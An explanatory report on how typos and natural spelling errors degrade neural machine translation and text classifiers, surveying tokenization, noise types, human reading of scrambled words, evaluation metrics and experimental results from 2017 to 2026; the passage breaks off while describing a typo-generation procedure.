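# Typos, natural noise and the robustness of neural machine translation and text models

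## How text models read words, and what noise and robustness mean

Robustness to misspelling is the degree to which a text-processing system gives the right output despite typing or spelling errors in its input. Researchers have studied it mainly in machine translation and in text classification, which sorts texts into categories such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Neural networks now do most of this work, and in a series of experiments between 2017 and 2020 they failed on misspellings that most readers understand easily. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) showed this early on with French, German and Czech text.

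Researchers usually call such errors noise. In this report, the word means errors in the text that a trained model receives. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) uses the same word for the defects it studies in training data, such as mismatched sentence pairs.

### From a sentence to symbols

Neural machine translation (NMT) is translation by a neural network trained on pairs of sentences, one in each language. The classic design has two halves. An encoder turns the source symbols x₁, …, xₘ into vectors h₁, …, hₘ, each of which reflects one symbol and its surroundings. A decoder then writes the translation one symbol at a time. To choose output symbol i, it combines the symbol it has just written, its own internal state and a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors,

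$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j,$$

where the weight α_ij expresses how much source position j matters for output position i. The network learns these weights along with everything else. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, used a recurrent version, which works through the sentence step by step. Later systems mostly use the transformer, which mixes information across all positions at once. Large language models (LLMs) often have no separate encoder and treat the source sentence as part of the decoder's context. In all of these designs one bad symbol can do damage beyond its own position, because it colours the vectors around it and because the decoder builds on whatever it has already written.

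What counts as a symbol is a design choice, and it largely settles what a typo looks like from the model's side.

The oldest method is to treat each whole word as a unit. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically 30,000 to 50,000 words in 2015 systems, and replaces every other word with a single "unknown" symbol. This is a problem even without typos, because no fixed vocabulary can include every name, compound and inflected form.

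Sennrich and colleagues proposed subword units instead, which are pieces of words learned from frequent letter sequences in the training text. Their method, byte pair encoding, starts by splitting every word into single characters plus an end-of-word mark. It counts all adjacent pairs of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. Frequent words end up as one symbol, while rare ones stay in pieces. In their toy example, the method learns the units "low" and a word-final "er" from the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". It then splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" + "er", as a translator would want. But if the word is misspelled "lwoer", the same merges produce "l" + "w" + "o" + "er".

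The third option is to feed in characters. Some systems read the sentence as a string of letters. Others still divide it into words but compute each word's vector from its spelling. The charCNN does this by sliding convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) along the letters and keeping each filter's strongest response.

### What one swapped pair does

If "development" is mistyped as "develpoment", a whole-word model receives only the unknown symbol, the same one it would receive for a foreign name or a string of gibberish. A subword model receives pieces of the typo instead. In *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024), "development" is a single unit when spelled correctly, but the typo splits into "de" + "vel" + "p" + "oment". An inserted letter can be more misleading. In the same paper, "develfopment" splits into "dev" + "elf" + "op" + "ment", which includes the unrelated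 word "elf".

A character model should handle "develpoment" better, because nine of the eleven letters are still in place, but the typo can still affect it. Belinkov and Bisk gave their charCNN filters a width of six letters, and every six-letter stretch of the misspelled word contains at least one displaced letter, so none matches the correct spelling.

Typos make models split words into more pieces. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) found that neighbouring-key typos raised the average number of subword pieces per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for a conventional translation model and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that, at the same rate of corruption, random character changes disturb the sequence of pieces four to ten times as much as deleting whole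 words. How much a typo splits a word depends on the tokenizer, the program that does the splitting. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable, because one wrong letter breaks a familiar unit into unfamiliar ones, while tokenizers with smaller pieces split the correct and mistyped versions of a word more similarly.

Fragmentation does not explain all the harm that typos do, though. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the LLM Llama 2 internally reassembles split words. They took words that the model normally receives as one unit, split them into two to five pieces, and checked at each layer whether the vector for the last piece lay closest to that of the original word. The model recovered more than 80% of the words at its best layer when they were correctly spelled and cut at arbitrary points, but about 40% when a typo caused the split. The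 model therefore copes rather well with unfamiliar pieces as long as the letters are right, so a good part of the harm must come from the wrong letters themselves.

### Kinds of noise

Synthetic noise is errors generated by a rule, while natural noise is errors that people made. The types below are common in the literature. The examples of swaps, neighbouring keys and scrambles come from Belinkov and Bisk, and the natural error comes from their German data.

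| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Two adjacent letters change places | noise → nosie |
| Deletion | One letter drops out | noise → nose |
| Insertion | An extra letter appears, often a doubled one | noise → noisse |
| Neighbouring key | A letter gives way to one beside it on the keyboard | noise → noide |
| Scrambled middle | All letters but the first and last change order | noise → nisoe |
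| Full scramble | All letters change order | noise → iones |
| Natural error | A person misspells the word | Trotzdem → Trozdem ("nevertheless") |

The deletion example produces another real word, so a whole-word model receives a valid symbol with the wrong meaning. This may be worse than receiving an unknown symbol.

Natural errors follow sound and grammar more than the mechanics of typing. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of their natural German errors by hand and attributed 34% to pronunciation ("Trozdem" sounds the same as "Trotzdem") and 32% to omitted letters. None of their four types of synthetic noise imitates either kind of error. The sample is very small, but it gives a reason to doubt that a model that handles random letter swaps will also handle the errors people make.

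Researchers disagree about which errors count as "natural". Belinkov and Bisk used the term for individual misspelled words that they collected from Wikipedia edit histories and learners' essays, then substituted into clean sentences. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) call such data "hybrid" and keep "natural" for errors in the text where they first occurred. They also point out that some misspellings are deliberate, for emphasis ("woooow") or to evade a content filter, and that the field has no agreed definition of a misspelling.

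### How people read jumbled words

Papers on this subject often begin with a text that circulated on the internet in September 2003. According to the text, which was itself written in scrambled spelling, research at Cambridge University had found that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Belinkov and Bisk ran a German version through translation systems, which produced nonsense. The text's claim needs some correction before it can serve as a standard for machines.

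There was no such Cambridge study. A researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, which has a large language group, had never heard of one and traced the idea to a Nottingham doctoral thesis, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition* (Rawlinson, 1976). By his own later count, Rawlinson ran about 36 experiments, and in some of them he kept two letters in place at each end of the word instead of one. He concluded that readers identify the middle letters largely independently of their position. In a 1999 letter to *New Scientist* he went further, writing that randomising the middle letters had "little or no effect" on skilled readers' understanding.

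Readers can still understand text with transposed letters, but they read it more slowly. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tracked the eye movements of 30 students reading 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had letters transposed. The students read normal text at 255 words a minute. They slowed to 227 when the swaps were inside words (11% slower), 189 when they were at the ends, and 163 when they were at the beginnings (36% slower). They answered comprehension questions accurately, though half reported a few words they had not understood. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, found the same order of difficulty in younger and older adults, who answered 94% of comprehension questions correctly on average.

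Those figures are for swaps of adjacent letters, the mildest kind of jumbling. The viral text allows the middle letters to appear in any order, so "manslaughter" can become "magltheuansr", an example from the MRC unit's page that few people will read at a glance. According to the page, the viral text itself is easy to read because most letters move only a little, readers can guess what is coming, and short words hardly change, which keeps the grammar intact. Correspondents told the unit that scrambled Finnish was very hard to read and scrambled Hebrew impossible.

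People also find replaced letters much harder to read than displaced ones. Rayner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced those inside words ("pncblem" for "problem") and tripled when the new letters looked different. A neighbouring-key typo also replaces letters, although it changes only one and those examples change two. There is therefore no reason to assume that people handle every type of noise in the table equally well.

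Still, scrambling the inner letters of English words destroys little information. The British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, contains 1,094,782 distinct word forms. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) found that only 1,372 of them become indistinguishable from another word when the order of the inner letters is ignored, as "form" and "from" do. They then blanked out such words in 2.55 million sentences and had BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps, choose between the candidates. It picked the right one 96.6% of the time from the surrounding words alone, which were correctly spelled. So when a translation system fails on scrambled English, the reason is rarely that the text lacks the information needed to translate it.

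### Scoring a translation

A classifier's answer is right or wrong, so accuracy is a sufficient measure. Translations need a graded score, and three are common.

BLEU scores a system's output from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human reference translation. It calculates the share of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the output is too short. Words must match exactly, so a name with one wrong letter counts as a wrong word.

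The chrF score does the same kind of matching on sequences of characters, so that a nearly correct word earns part of its credit. It combines precision P (how much of the output is in the reference) and recall R (how much of the reference is in the output) as

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

Sennrich and colleagues used the version with β = 3, which favours recall.

COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. It takes in the source sentence, the output and a reference, so it can give a high score to a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. If the source contains typos, they could distort COMET's score as well as the translation. Peters and Martins avoid this by giving COMET the clean source, so that the score measures how well the system translated what the writer meant. A five-point drop on one of these scales has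 no fixed equivalent on another.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Let s be a clean sentence with correct output y, let f be the model, and let q(f(s′), y) be the quality of its output on an altered sentence s′. For a classifier q is 1 or 0; for a translator it is a score for the sentence. Average-case robustness is the expected quality when a random process N(s) introduces the errors:

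$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim N(s)}\; q(f(s'), y).$$

For worst-case, or adversarial, robustness the random process gives way to a set A(s) of permitted alterations, for example all versions of s with one inner swap. For each sentence only the most damaging member counts:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)}\;\min_{s' \in A(s)}\; q(f(s'), y).$$

If the random errors all lie within A(s), the worst-case score can never exceed the average-case score, because a minimum is never above a mean. The gap can be large. If a sentence has 20 words with four possible inner swaps each, there are 80 versions with one swap. A classifier that gets one of the 80 wrong scores 98.75% on that sentence in the average case and zero in the worst case. Allowing a swap in each of two words adds 3,040 versions on which the classifier could fail.

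Both numbers depend on the experimenter's choices. A model's average-case robustness to swaps can differ greatly from its robustness to neighbouring-key errors, and the worst-case number means little unless people can still read everything in A(s).

Worst-case accuracy is harder to measure than average accuracy. Random sampling gives a good estimate of the average, but finding the true minimum may require trying every permitted alteration, so attackers use shortcuts. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), BERT classified the sentiment of film-review sentences with 92.9% accuracy on clean text. One randomly placed typo lowered this to 86.1%, and one typo placed using the model's gradients (which show where a change would affect the model most) lowered it to 69.0%. With ten typos, however, random placement lowered accuracy to 39.3% and gradient-guided placement only to 53.0%, so the gradient-guided attack had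 not found the worst case. Accuracy under any given attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a model may score well because the attack was weak.

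## Experiments that put spelling errors into clean sentences

The simplest way to measure how typos affect a model is to add errors to test sentences with known right answers and run the model again. The reference translation or label stays the same, so the fall in the score measures the harm. The result depends heavily on how many errors the experimenter adds and of what kind. Most experiments of this type date from 2017 to 2021, and their numbers describe the models of that time. Later models cope much better. According to Sperduti and Moreo, GPT-4 comes close to human resilience to misspellings.

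### Three translation systems and a table of real errors

Belinkov and Bisk tested three translation systems that handle spelling in different ways. Char2char reads and writes single characters. Nematus, a toolkit behind several top entries in translation competitions, uses subword units from byte pair encoding. The third system, a charCNN, outputs whole English words. The researchers used pretrained char2char and Nematus models and trained the charCNN on transcripts of TED talks. All three systems translated TED talks from German and Czech into English, and the charCNN also translated from French. The test sets had between 800 and 1,400 sentences per language.

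Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of misspelled sentences with translations to use, so they made one from a look-up table of errors. The French errors came from Wikipedia's edit histories, which record a word before and after someone corrected it, and covered 65,156 words. For German they combined Wikipedia revisions with essays by language learners, which gave only 1,344 words. The 6,036 Czech words came from essays by non-native speakers. Each word had between two and three recorded misspellings on average. They replaced every word in the test sentences that had an entry in the table, choosing at random if there were several misspellings. This changed 41% of the French words, 40% of the German and 51% of the Czech.

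The synthetic noise was more extensive. One type swapped two inner letters in every word of four or more letters, another replaced one letter in every word with a letter from a neighbouring key, and a third scrambled every word completely. The BLEU scores were as follows:

| Language and system | Clean | Natural errors | Inner swap | Neighbouring key | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 |
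| German, char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 10.20 | 6.56 | 7.13 | 1.50 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 11.42 | 3.90 | 2.88 | 0.25 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 11.88 | 2.94 | 1.41 | 0.66 |
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 17.42 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 1.71 |

Every system lost more than half its score under every kind of noise. Nematus scored 0.61 on German with neighbouring-key typos, which means that almost nothing in its output matched the reference. Natural errors also lowered the scores of Google Translate, a commercial product, from 43.3 to 16.7 on French, from 38.7 to 18.6 on German and from 26.5 to 12.3 on Czech. Running Google's own spell checker first recovered only part of the loss in French and German and none in Czech.

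### Characters or subwords

The systems that read characters seem to do better in the table. With neighbouring-key typos, the charCNN kept 18% of its German score, char2char 10% and Nematus 2%. With the natural Czech errors, however, Nematus had the highest score of the three. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reading characters, because only the charCNN was trained on TED talks and the systems differ in many other ways.

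A few months earlier, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) had made a fairer comparison in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*. They trained two German–English systems on the same data and tested them on news text. Both systems produced subword units as output, but one took subword units as input and the other took characters.

| Noise in the German source | Reads subwords | Reads characters |
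|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| 5% chance of a swap at each letter | 19.8 | 25.0 |
| 5% of characters replaced at random | 16.1 | 21.7 |
| Inner letters of all words scrambled | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Reading characters reduced the loss from scattered typos by 40 to 50% but lowered scores on clean text by about one point. It hardly helped against scrambling.

Heigold and colleagues also tested morphological tagging, the labelling of each word with its part of speech and grammatical form. Accuracy on English fell from around 95% to around 80% when they scrambled the letters within words or corrupted 10% of the letters, which they equate with a typo in every second word. An older, non-neural tagger did 5 to 10% worse than the networks under all kinds of noise, so the weakness was not limited to neural networks, at least in tagging.

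### What the failed translations looked like

Belinkov and Bisk gave a scrambled German version of the viral "Cambridge" text to a native speaker who had never seen it, and this person translated it without trouble. The systems failed in three different ways:

- char2char got stuck in a loop. It wrote "Cambridge Universtte is one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten" and then repeated most of this.
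- Nematus copied most of the scrambled German words into its output.
- The charCNN wrote real English words with no connection to the source, including "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling".

This example covers one sentence and one reader, so it illustrates the gap between people and machines but does not measure it. It is also an extreme case, since nearly every long word is scrambled.

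Heigold and colleagues give a milder example. In February 2017 they had Google Translate translate an English sentence about a restaurant bill into German, which it did perfectly. They then swapped a few neighbouring letters in the English. The system left "mneu" and "whne" untranslated. Two swaps had turned "on" into "no", and there it wrote "nicht", the German for "not". This is arguably worse, because a reader of the translation can't tell that the source contained an error. Another swap had changed a price from $10.74 to $1.074. A human translator couldn't have corrected that either, so even mild synthetic noise sometimes destroys information that the translation needs.

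### How many misspelled words are realistic?

Very few people misspell 40% of their words. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) collected error rates from texts in which annotators had marked and corrected the mistakes. They expressed each rate as a share of tokens (words and punctuation marks).

| Writers | Tokens with an error |
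|---|---|
| Native English students | 4.7% |
| Learners of English, three collections | 6.6–11.7% |
| Native Czech students | 5.8% |
| Czech web discussions | 15.6% |
| Learners of German | 16.8% |
| Learners of Czech | 22.1% |

These figures include mistakes in grammar and punctuation, so the rates for misspellings alone must be lower. Even with those mistakes counted, Belinkov and Bisk altered about twice as many words as the least accurate writers in the table got wrong, and roughly eight times as many as the native students did. Their synthetic noise was heavier still. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) tried swapping letters in all the words of an English reading test, but this sometimes made the text hard for people too, so it altered only 7.1% of the words.

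Belinkov and Bisk also plotted the scores of Nematus and char2char against the share of altered German words, and concluded that even small amounts of noise cause substantial drops. The most useful numbers for lower noise levels come from Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They used the same TED data and the same kind of error table, with a transformer that reads words through a character network, but varied the probability that a word with an entry in the table would be replaced. These are the BLEU scores of the model they trained only on clean text, with the share of tokens actually misspelled in brackets.

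| Source language | Clean | Low dose | Medium dose | Full dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.20 | 32.73 (2.4%) | 27.93 (9.7%) | 12.49 (39.4%) |
| French | 39.61 | 37.34 (3.3%) | 30.48 (13.5%) | 11.48 (53.7%) |
| Czech | 27.48 | 26.63 (1.6%) | 24.31 (6.1%) | 16.64 (24.5%) |

At full dose, the German result confirms the earlier one. The transformer lost 63% of its score with 39% of the tokens misspelled, and the charCNN of Belinkov and Bisk had lost 60% with 40%. However, the transformer lost only 4% of its German score at the low dose and 18% at the medium dose. For French and Czech, the two papers report rather different shares of misspelled words despite using the same sources of errors, and neither explains the difference.

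The loss is also close to proportional to the share of misspelled tokens. BLEU falls by between 0.4 and 0.7 points per percentage point of misspelled tokens at every error rate tested in all three languages, with no sudden drop. Náplava and colleagues found the same roughly linear decline in a different Czech–English system, and in tagging and name recognition too, with errors in up to 30% of tokens. To make the errors realistic, they measured how often each kind of mistake occurs in the corrected texts, then generated mistakes in those proportions at different overall rates. The number of errors affected performance far more than the mix of error types.

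By this rule, misspelling 5% of the words in a German text would lower the transformer's score by about three points out of 34. That loss matters, because fewer than five points separated the best and worst of the three German systems on clean text in the 2017 test, but it is much smaller than the full-dose figures suggest. The claim that natural noise "breaks" translation holds for the dose that Belinkov and Bisk used, but it is too strong for the text that most writers produce.

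Very heavy noise occurs in at least one realistic case. People writing informal Czech online often leave out all the accents, which alters a large share of the words. Náplava and colleagues found that stripping the accents lowered their translation system's score by about 10 BLEU points.

### Are real errors milder than random ones?

In the 2017 results, natural errors did less damage than swaps or neighbouring-key typos for every system and language. The neighbouring-key noise changed every word and the natural errors only 40 to 51% of them, so the results don't show that models handle human errors better. The natural errors also fell mostly on short words, because the German and Czech tables were small. Among words of more than four letters, Belinkov and Bisk could replace only 25% in German and 32% in Czech, so most of the longer words, which tend to carry the content, were unchanged.

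*From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) came closer to a fair comparison by setting natural misspellings and neighbouring-key typos to alter the same share of words. The misspellings came from the Wikipedia errors of Belinkov and Bisk. The paper tested RoBERTa, a model with the same design as BERT but trained longer and on more text, on natural language inference, where the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With a target of 20% of words, accuracy fell from 90.4% to nearly the same level for both kinds of noise, 78.4% with natural errors and 76.9% with typos. The gap widened at a target of 80% (56.3% against 44.2%), but at that setting the program also changed more letters within each word, so the amounts of noise no longer matched. Natural errors may therefore have seemed milder in the translation test mostly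 because they altered less of the text.

Natural errors differ in kind from synthetic ones. The German sample that Belinkov and Bisk examined by hand contained many errors of pronunciation and omission, along with wrong verb forms, switched letters ("Eltren" for "Eltern", parents), extra letters and spelling variants. A few words combined several errors, such as "Deitellhandfachfrau" for "Detailhandelsfachfrau", a saleswoman in a shop. The French errors were mostly wrong accents, words confused with others that sound the same, and wrong grammatical endings. Learners of Czech mixed up voiced and voiceless consonants, such as z and s, and chose wrong inflections. Many of these mistakes produce a correctly spelled word in the wrong place, which a letter-swapping program would produce only by accident. The difference matters most for training, because models trained only on synthetic noise did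 poorly on the natural errors.

### One typo in a classifier's input

A single typo can lower a classifier's accuracy, even though the classifier only has to choose among a few labels. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, put one typo (a swap or a neighbouring-key error) into a randomly chosen word of the second sentence. Five of their six models lost between 3 and 12 percentage points. The sixth, which was the most accurate on clean text, fell from 74.2% to 51.1%, on a task where random guessing scores 33%.

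Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, gave the same test sentences to three transformers pretrained on huge amounts of general text. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 85.3%, XLNet's from 89.2% to 83.5%, and BERT's from 86.0% to 79.5%. Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than earlier recurrent networks. The evidence for this is thin on typos, since BERT lost 7.6% of its accuracy and the simplest recurrent network in the comparison lost 7.4%. The transformers look much more robust only when compared with the one network that did exceptionally badly.

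Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, report larger losses. They trained BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and the older model ELMo on clean data for five tasks, then altered one word in each test item. Deleting one letter lowered BERT's score at sorting questions by type from 90.4 to 76.2. One neighbouring-key error lowered RoBERTa's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews from 94.0% to 75.1%. The average loss over seven kinds of character change, including changes of case and common misspellings from a Wikipedia list, ranged from 8 to 18 points depending on the model and task.

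ELMo, which builds its words from characters, was the least accurate model on clean questions, but its accuracy fell the least when spelling errors were added. With one inserted letter it scored 80.4 on question types, ahead of BERT's 77.4, although it was more than five points behind on clean text. This fits the advantage of character input that Heigold and colleagues found in translation.

The size of these losses, however, is hard to reconcile with other work. When Moradi and Samwald allowed up to four changes per item instead of one, BERT's average loss on film reviews rose only from 17.4 to 21.3 points, so the first change did most of the damage. In *Adv-BERT*, BERT lost about seven points on similar data after the first typo in a randomly chosen word, and another five to eight after each of the next three. That pattern is more plausible, since each additional typo is another chance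 to hit an important word. The typos in *Adv-BERT* should also have been more harmful, because the program tried several for each word and kept the worst. Neither study explains the difference, and Moradi and Samwald's results are safer as evidence that single typos do harm than as a measure of how much.

They also had twenty people check a sample of the altered texts, and the participants judged that 94% were understandable and kept their meaning. The participants saw the original beside each altered version, which must have made the task easier, and the sample included some word-level changes, such as a repeated word.

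### Heavier noise and the role of the task

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta tested BERT because they were building a system that interviews job applicants over WhatsApp, and the applicants' messages were full of typos. In *Noisy Text Data* (2020), they replaced a growing share of all characters with ones from neighbouring keys. The first two rows of results are F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) for two collections of film reviews. The third row is the correlation between BERT's and human ratings of how similar two sentences are.

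| Characters replaced | None | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| SST-2 reviews | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

When noise is measured as a share of characters, even a low rate can affect many words. In one of the paper's examples, 5% noise puts typos into four of a sentence's twelve words. By 15% noise, BERT performs close to chance on the IMDB reviews.

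Kumar and colleagues added the noise before they divided the data into training and test sets, so the training data contained typos too. Training on similar errors usually helps, as Heigold and colleagues had already found for tagging and translation. Here it either helped too little or made the task harder to learn, and the experiment doesn't show which. Kumar and colleagues attribute the problem to BERT's tokenizer, which splits "natuee" (for "nature") into "nat" + "ue" + "e". To test this, they gave BERT whole words or six-letter sequences instead, and the results were worse. But BERT had not been pretrained on input in those forms, and they lowered its score on clean sentences too, so the test doesn't settle whether the tokenizer was the cause.

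The same spelling errors can greatly reduce a model's performance on one task and barely affect it on another. Eger and Benz tested RoBERTa on three tasks with their natural misspellings. When they aimed to misspell 80% of words, its accuracy fell from about 97% to 50% in labelling parts of speech and from 90% to 56% in natural language inference. Its detection of toxic online comments hardly suffered. The probability that it ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one, which would be 0.5 by guessing, fell from 0.93 to 0.90.

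In their survey, Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2007 experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues tested classifiers that simply counted words. They put typing errors into up to 40% of the words in news stories and newsgroup posts, which reduced the accuracy of topic classification less than expected. Agarwal and colleagues suggested that many of the damaged words carried little information and that plenty of clues to the topic remained. A long abusive comment probably has similar redundancy. A part-of-speech tagger cannot rely on this redundancy, because it must label every word, including the misspelled ones.

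Questions are especially vulnerable to typos because they are short and most of their words matter. In *Adv-BERT*, one typo in a randomly chosen word of a question reduced the share of exactly right answers from 80.4% to 35.6%, though again the program picked the most harmful typo it could find for that word. In film reviews, ten typos in the words with the least influence on BERT lowered its accuracy only from 92.9% to 83.9%. The damage from a random typo thus depends largely on how likely it is to fall in a word that decides the answer.

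## The same spelling errors given to larger models

The failures described so far belong to models that are small by present standards. To find out whether later systems share the weakness, Peters and Martins gave typing errors to four kinds of translation system:

- OPUS models are transformers trained from scratch for a single pair of languages. They have 74 to 235 million parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts during training).
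- NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and translates between 202 languages.
- Tower is an LLM with 7 billion parameters, built on Llama 2 and tuned for translation among ten languages.
- GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose LLM from OpenAI. Its size and training data are unknown.

The models translated the test sentences from English into German, French, Korean and Portuguese, and from each of these into English. In 10% to 100% of the words, Peters and Martins swapped two adjacent letters, dropped a letter, doubled a letter or substituted a neighbouring key. They used the usual keyboard layout for each language. Korean is written in syllable blocks, so they first broke the blocks into single keystrokes.

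To sum up each system's decline in one number, they fitted a straight line to its COMET scores. If p is the share of corrupted words, the line is

$$\text{COMET}(p) - \text{COMET}(0) \approx \beta p,$$

and β is the "COMET-slope". It is the number of points that a system would gain or lose if every word contained an error, so a value near zero means that the system is robust. These are the slopes for English to German, with the scores on clean text in the first row.

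| English to German | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on clean text | 84.61 | 87.82 | 88.21 | 88.52 |
| Slope, swapped letters | −73.61 | −22.45 | −19.42 | −3.89 |
| Slope, dropped letter | −69.40 | −22.13 | −18.42 | −6.59 |
| Slope, doubled letter | −56.35 | −3.73 | −3.21 | −1.14 |
| Slope, neighbouring key | −74.13 | −26.20 | −28.64 | −8.19 |

According to the fitted line, GPT-3.5 would score 84.6 when translating English text that has a swap in every word, the same as OPUS would score on clean English. With swaps in 10% of the words, OPUS would lose about seven points and GPT-3.5 less than half a point.

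The clean scores were much closer together, and English to German had the widest gap of the eight directions. From French to English, all four systems scored between 89.2 and 89.7 on clean text, but the swap slopes were −66.00 for OPUS and −5.85 for GPT-3.5. A test on clean text would not have shown this difference. OPUS had the steepest decline in every direction and with every type of error.

GPT-3.5 did much worse with Korean source text. Its swap slope from Korean to English was −20.89, hardly better than NLLB's −22.89.

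The larger systems' resilience also has a drawback. In translation from French, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English as the noise increased, even where translation quality fell. A reader who sees only the output may therefore have no sign that the source was mistranslated.

### Size, languages and tokenizers

Neither model size nor the number of languages fully explains why OPUS did so badly, and Peters and Martins leave the question open. The OPUS models are at least 14 times smaller than the others, and OPUS is the only one of the four that handles a single language pair. Peters and Martins tested both explanations by adding three multilingual models to the English–French swap test. NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters declined much like the 3.3-billion version, but M2M, with 1.2 billion, did nearly as badly as OPUS. A 600-million version of NLLB did worse than the 1.3-billion version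 but better than M2M, which is twice its size.

A similar contrast appears among LLMs. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean requests, at 71.8%. Typos lowered the accuracy of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, by 1.3 points, but they lowered Qwen2-7B's by nearly nine times as much. The exact ratio is unreliable because the figures come from a single run with 500 requests. However, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and size can't explain it because the two models are the same size.

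Within one family of models, larger models seem to be less affected by typos. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small models built for quick decisions. Heavy typos changed 16.0% of the answers from a 0.8-billion-parameter model and 8.0% of those from a 4-billion-parameter model in the same family.

Tokenizers explain little of the difference between the translation systems. Neighbouring-key typos roughly double the number of pieces per English word for both OPUS and GPT-3.5. In Korean, Tower and GPT-3.5 use much smaller pieces, so a typo changes less of the sequence. Peters and Martins regard this as a possible sign of a more robust tokenizer, but it did not consistently improve the translations. With a swap in every Korean word, Tower's sequence of pieces overlapped with the clean one by 50% and NLLB's by 28%, yet NLLB had the slightly better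 slope.

Splitting may still do harm. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, compared typos with filler words such as "um", which lengthen the input but leave the other words intact. In four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, typos in 10% of the words lowered accuracy on every task, while fillers hardly changed it, so the longer input did not cause the drop.

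They then looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of the input contributes to the next step. The fragments of misspelled words often received a disproportionate share. When 30% of the words contained swaps, these fragments received 53% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B, but only 17% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether moving this attention back to where it belongs would solve the problem, using 100 school mathematics problems per model. They ran each model on the misspelled problems but substituted the attention pattern, the vectors for the input pieces, or both from a run on the clean version. Misspellings had lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 34 percentage points. Restoring the clean vectors recovered 56% of that loss and restoring both recovered 71%, but restoring only the attention pattern made the loss 41% larger. Restoring both also recovered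 about half of the losses in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The results for Qwen3.5-9B were too uncertain to interpret.

The likely reason is that correct attention is useless or harmful when it leads to the wrong content. The model uses what is left of the misspelled word in the fragments to guess what the writer meant. This explanation agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that wrong letters do more harm than unfamiliar ways of splitting a word. It also suggests that robust models differ from others in how well they have learned to interpret misspelled words, which would depend on their training.

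### Has pretraining taught models to read typos?

None of the open models that Peters and Martins tested was trained specifically to handle noise. But LLMs learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where misspellings are common. If they learned to handle typos from this text, they should handle the errors people commonly make better than arbitrary ones.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, give some evidence on this. Their program, MulTypo, imitates people typing on a physical keyboard. It works through a text as follows:

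1. It picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because long words attract more typos. It skips numbers, whether in digits or in words.
2. It picks a position in the word. The first letter is never chosen, and later letters are more likely than earlier ones.
3. It deletes the letter, replaces it, swaps it with the next one or inserts an extra letter. Insertions are about half as common as each of the others. Wrong letters come from the keys immediately to the left and right, and swaps involve only letters typed with different hands.
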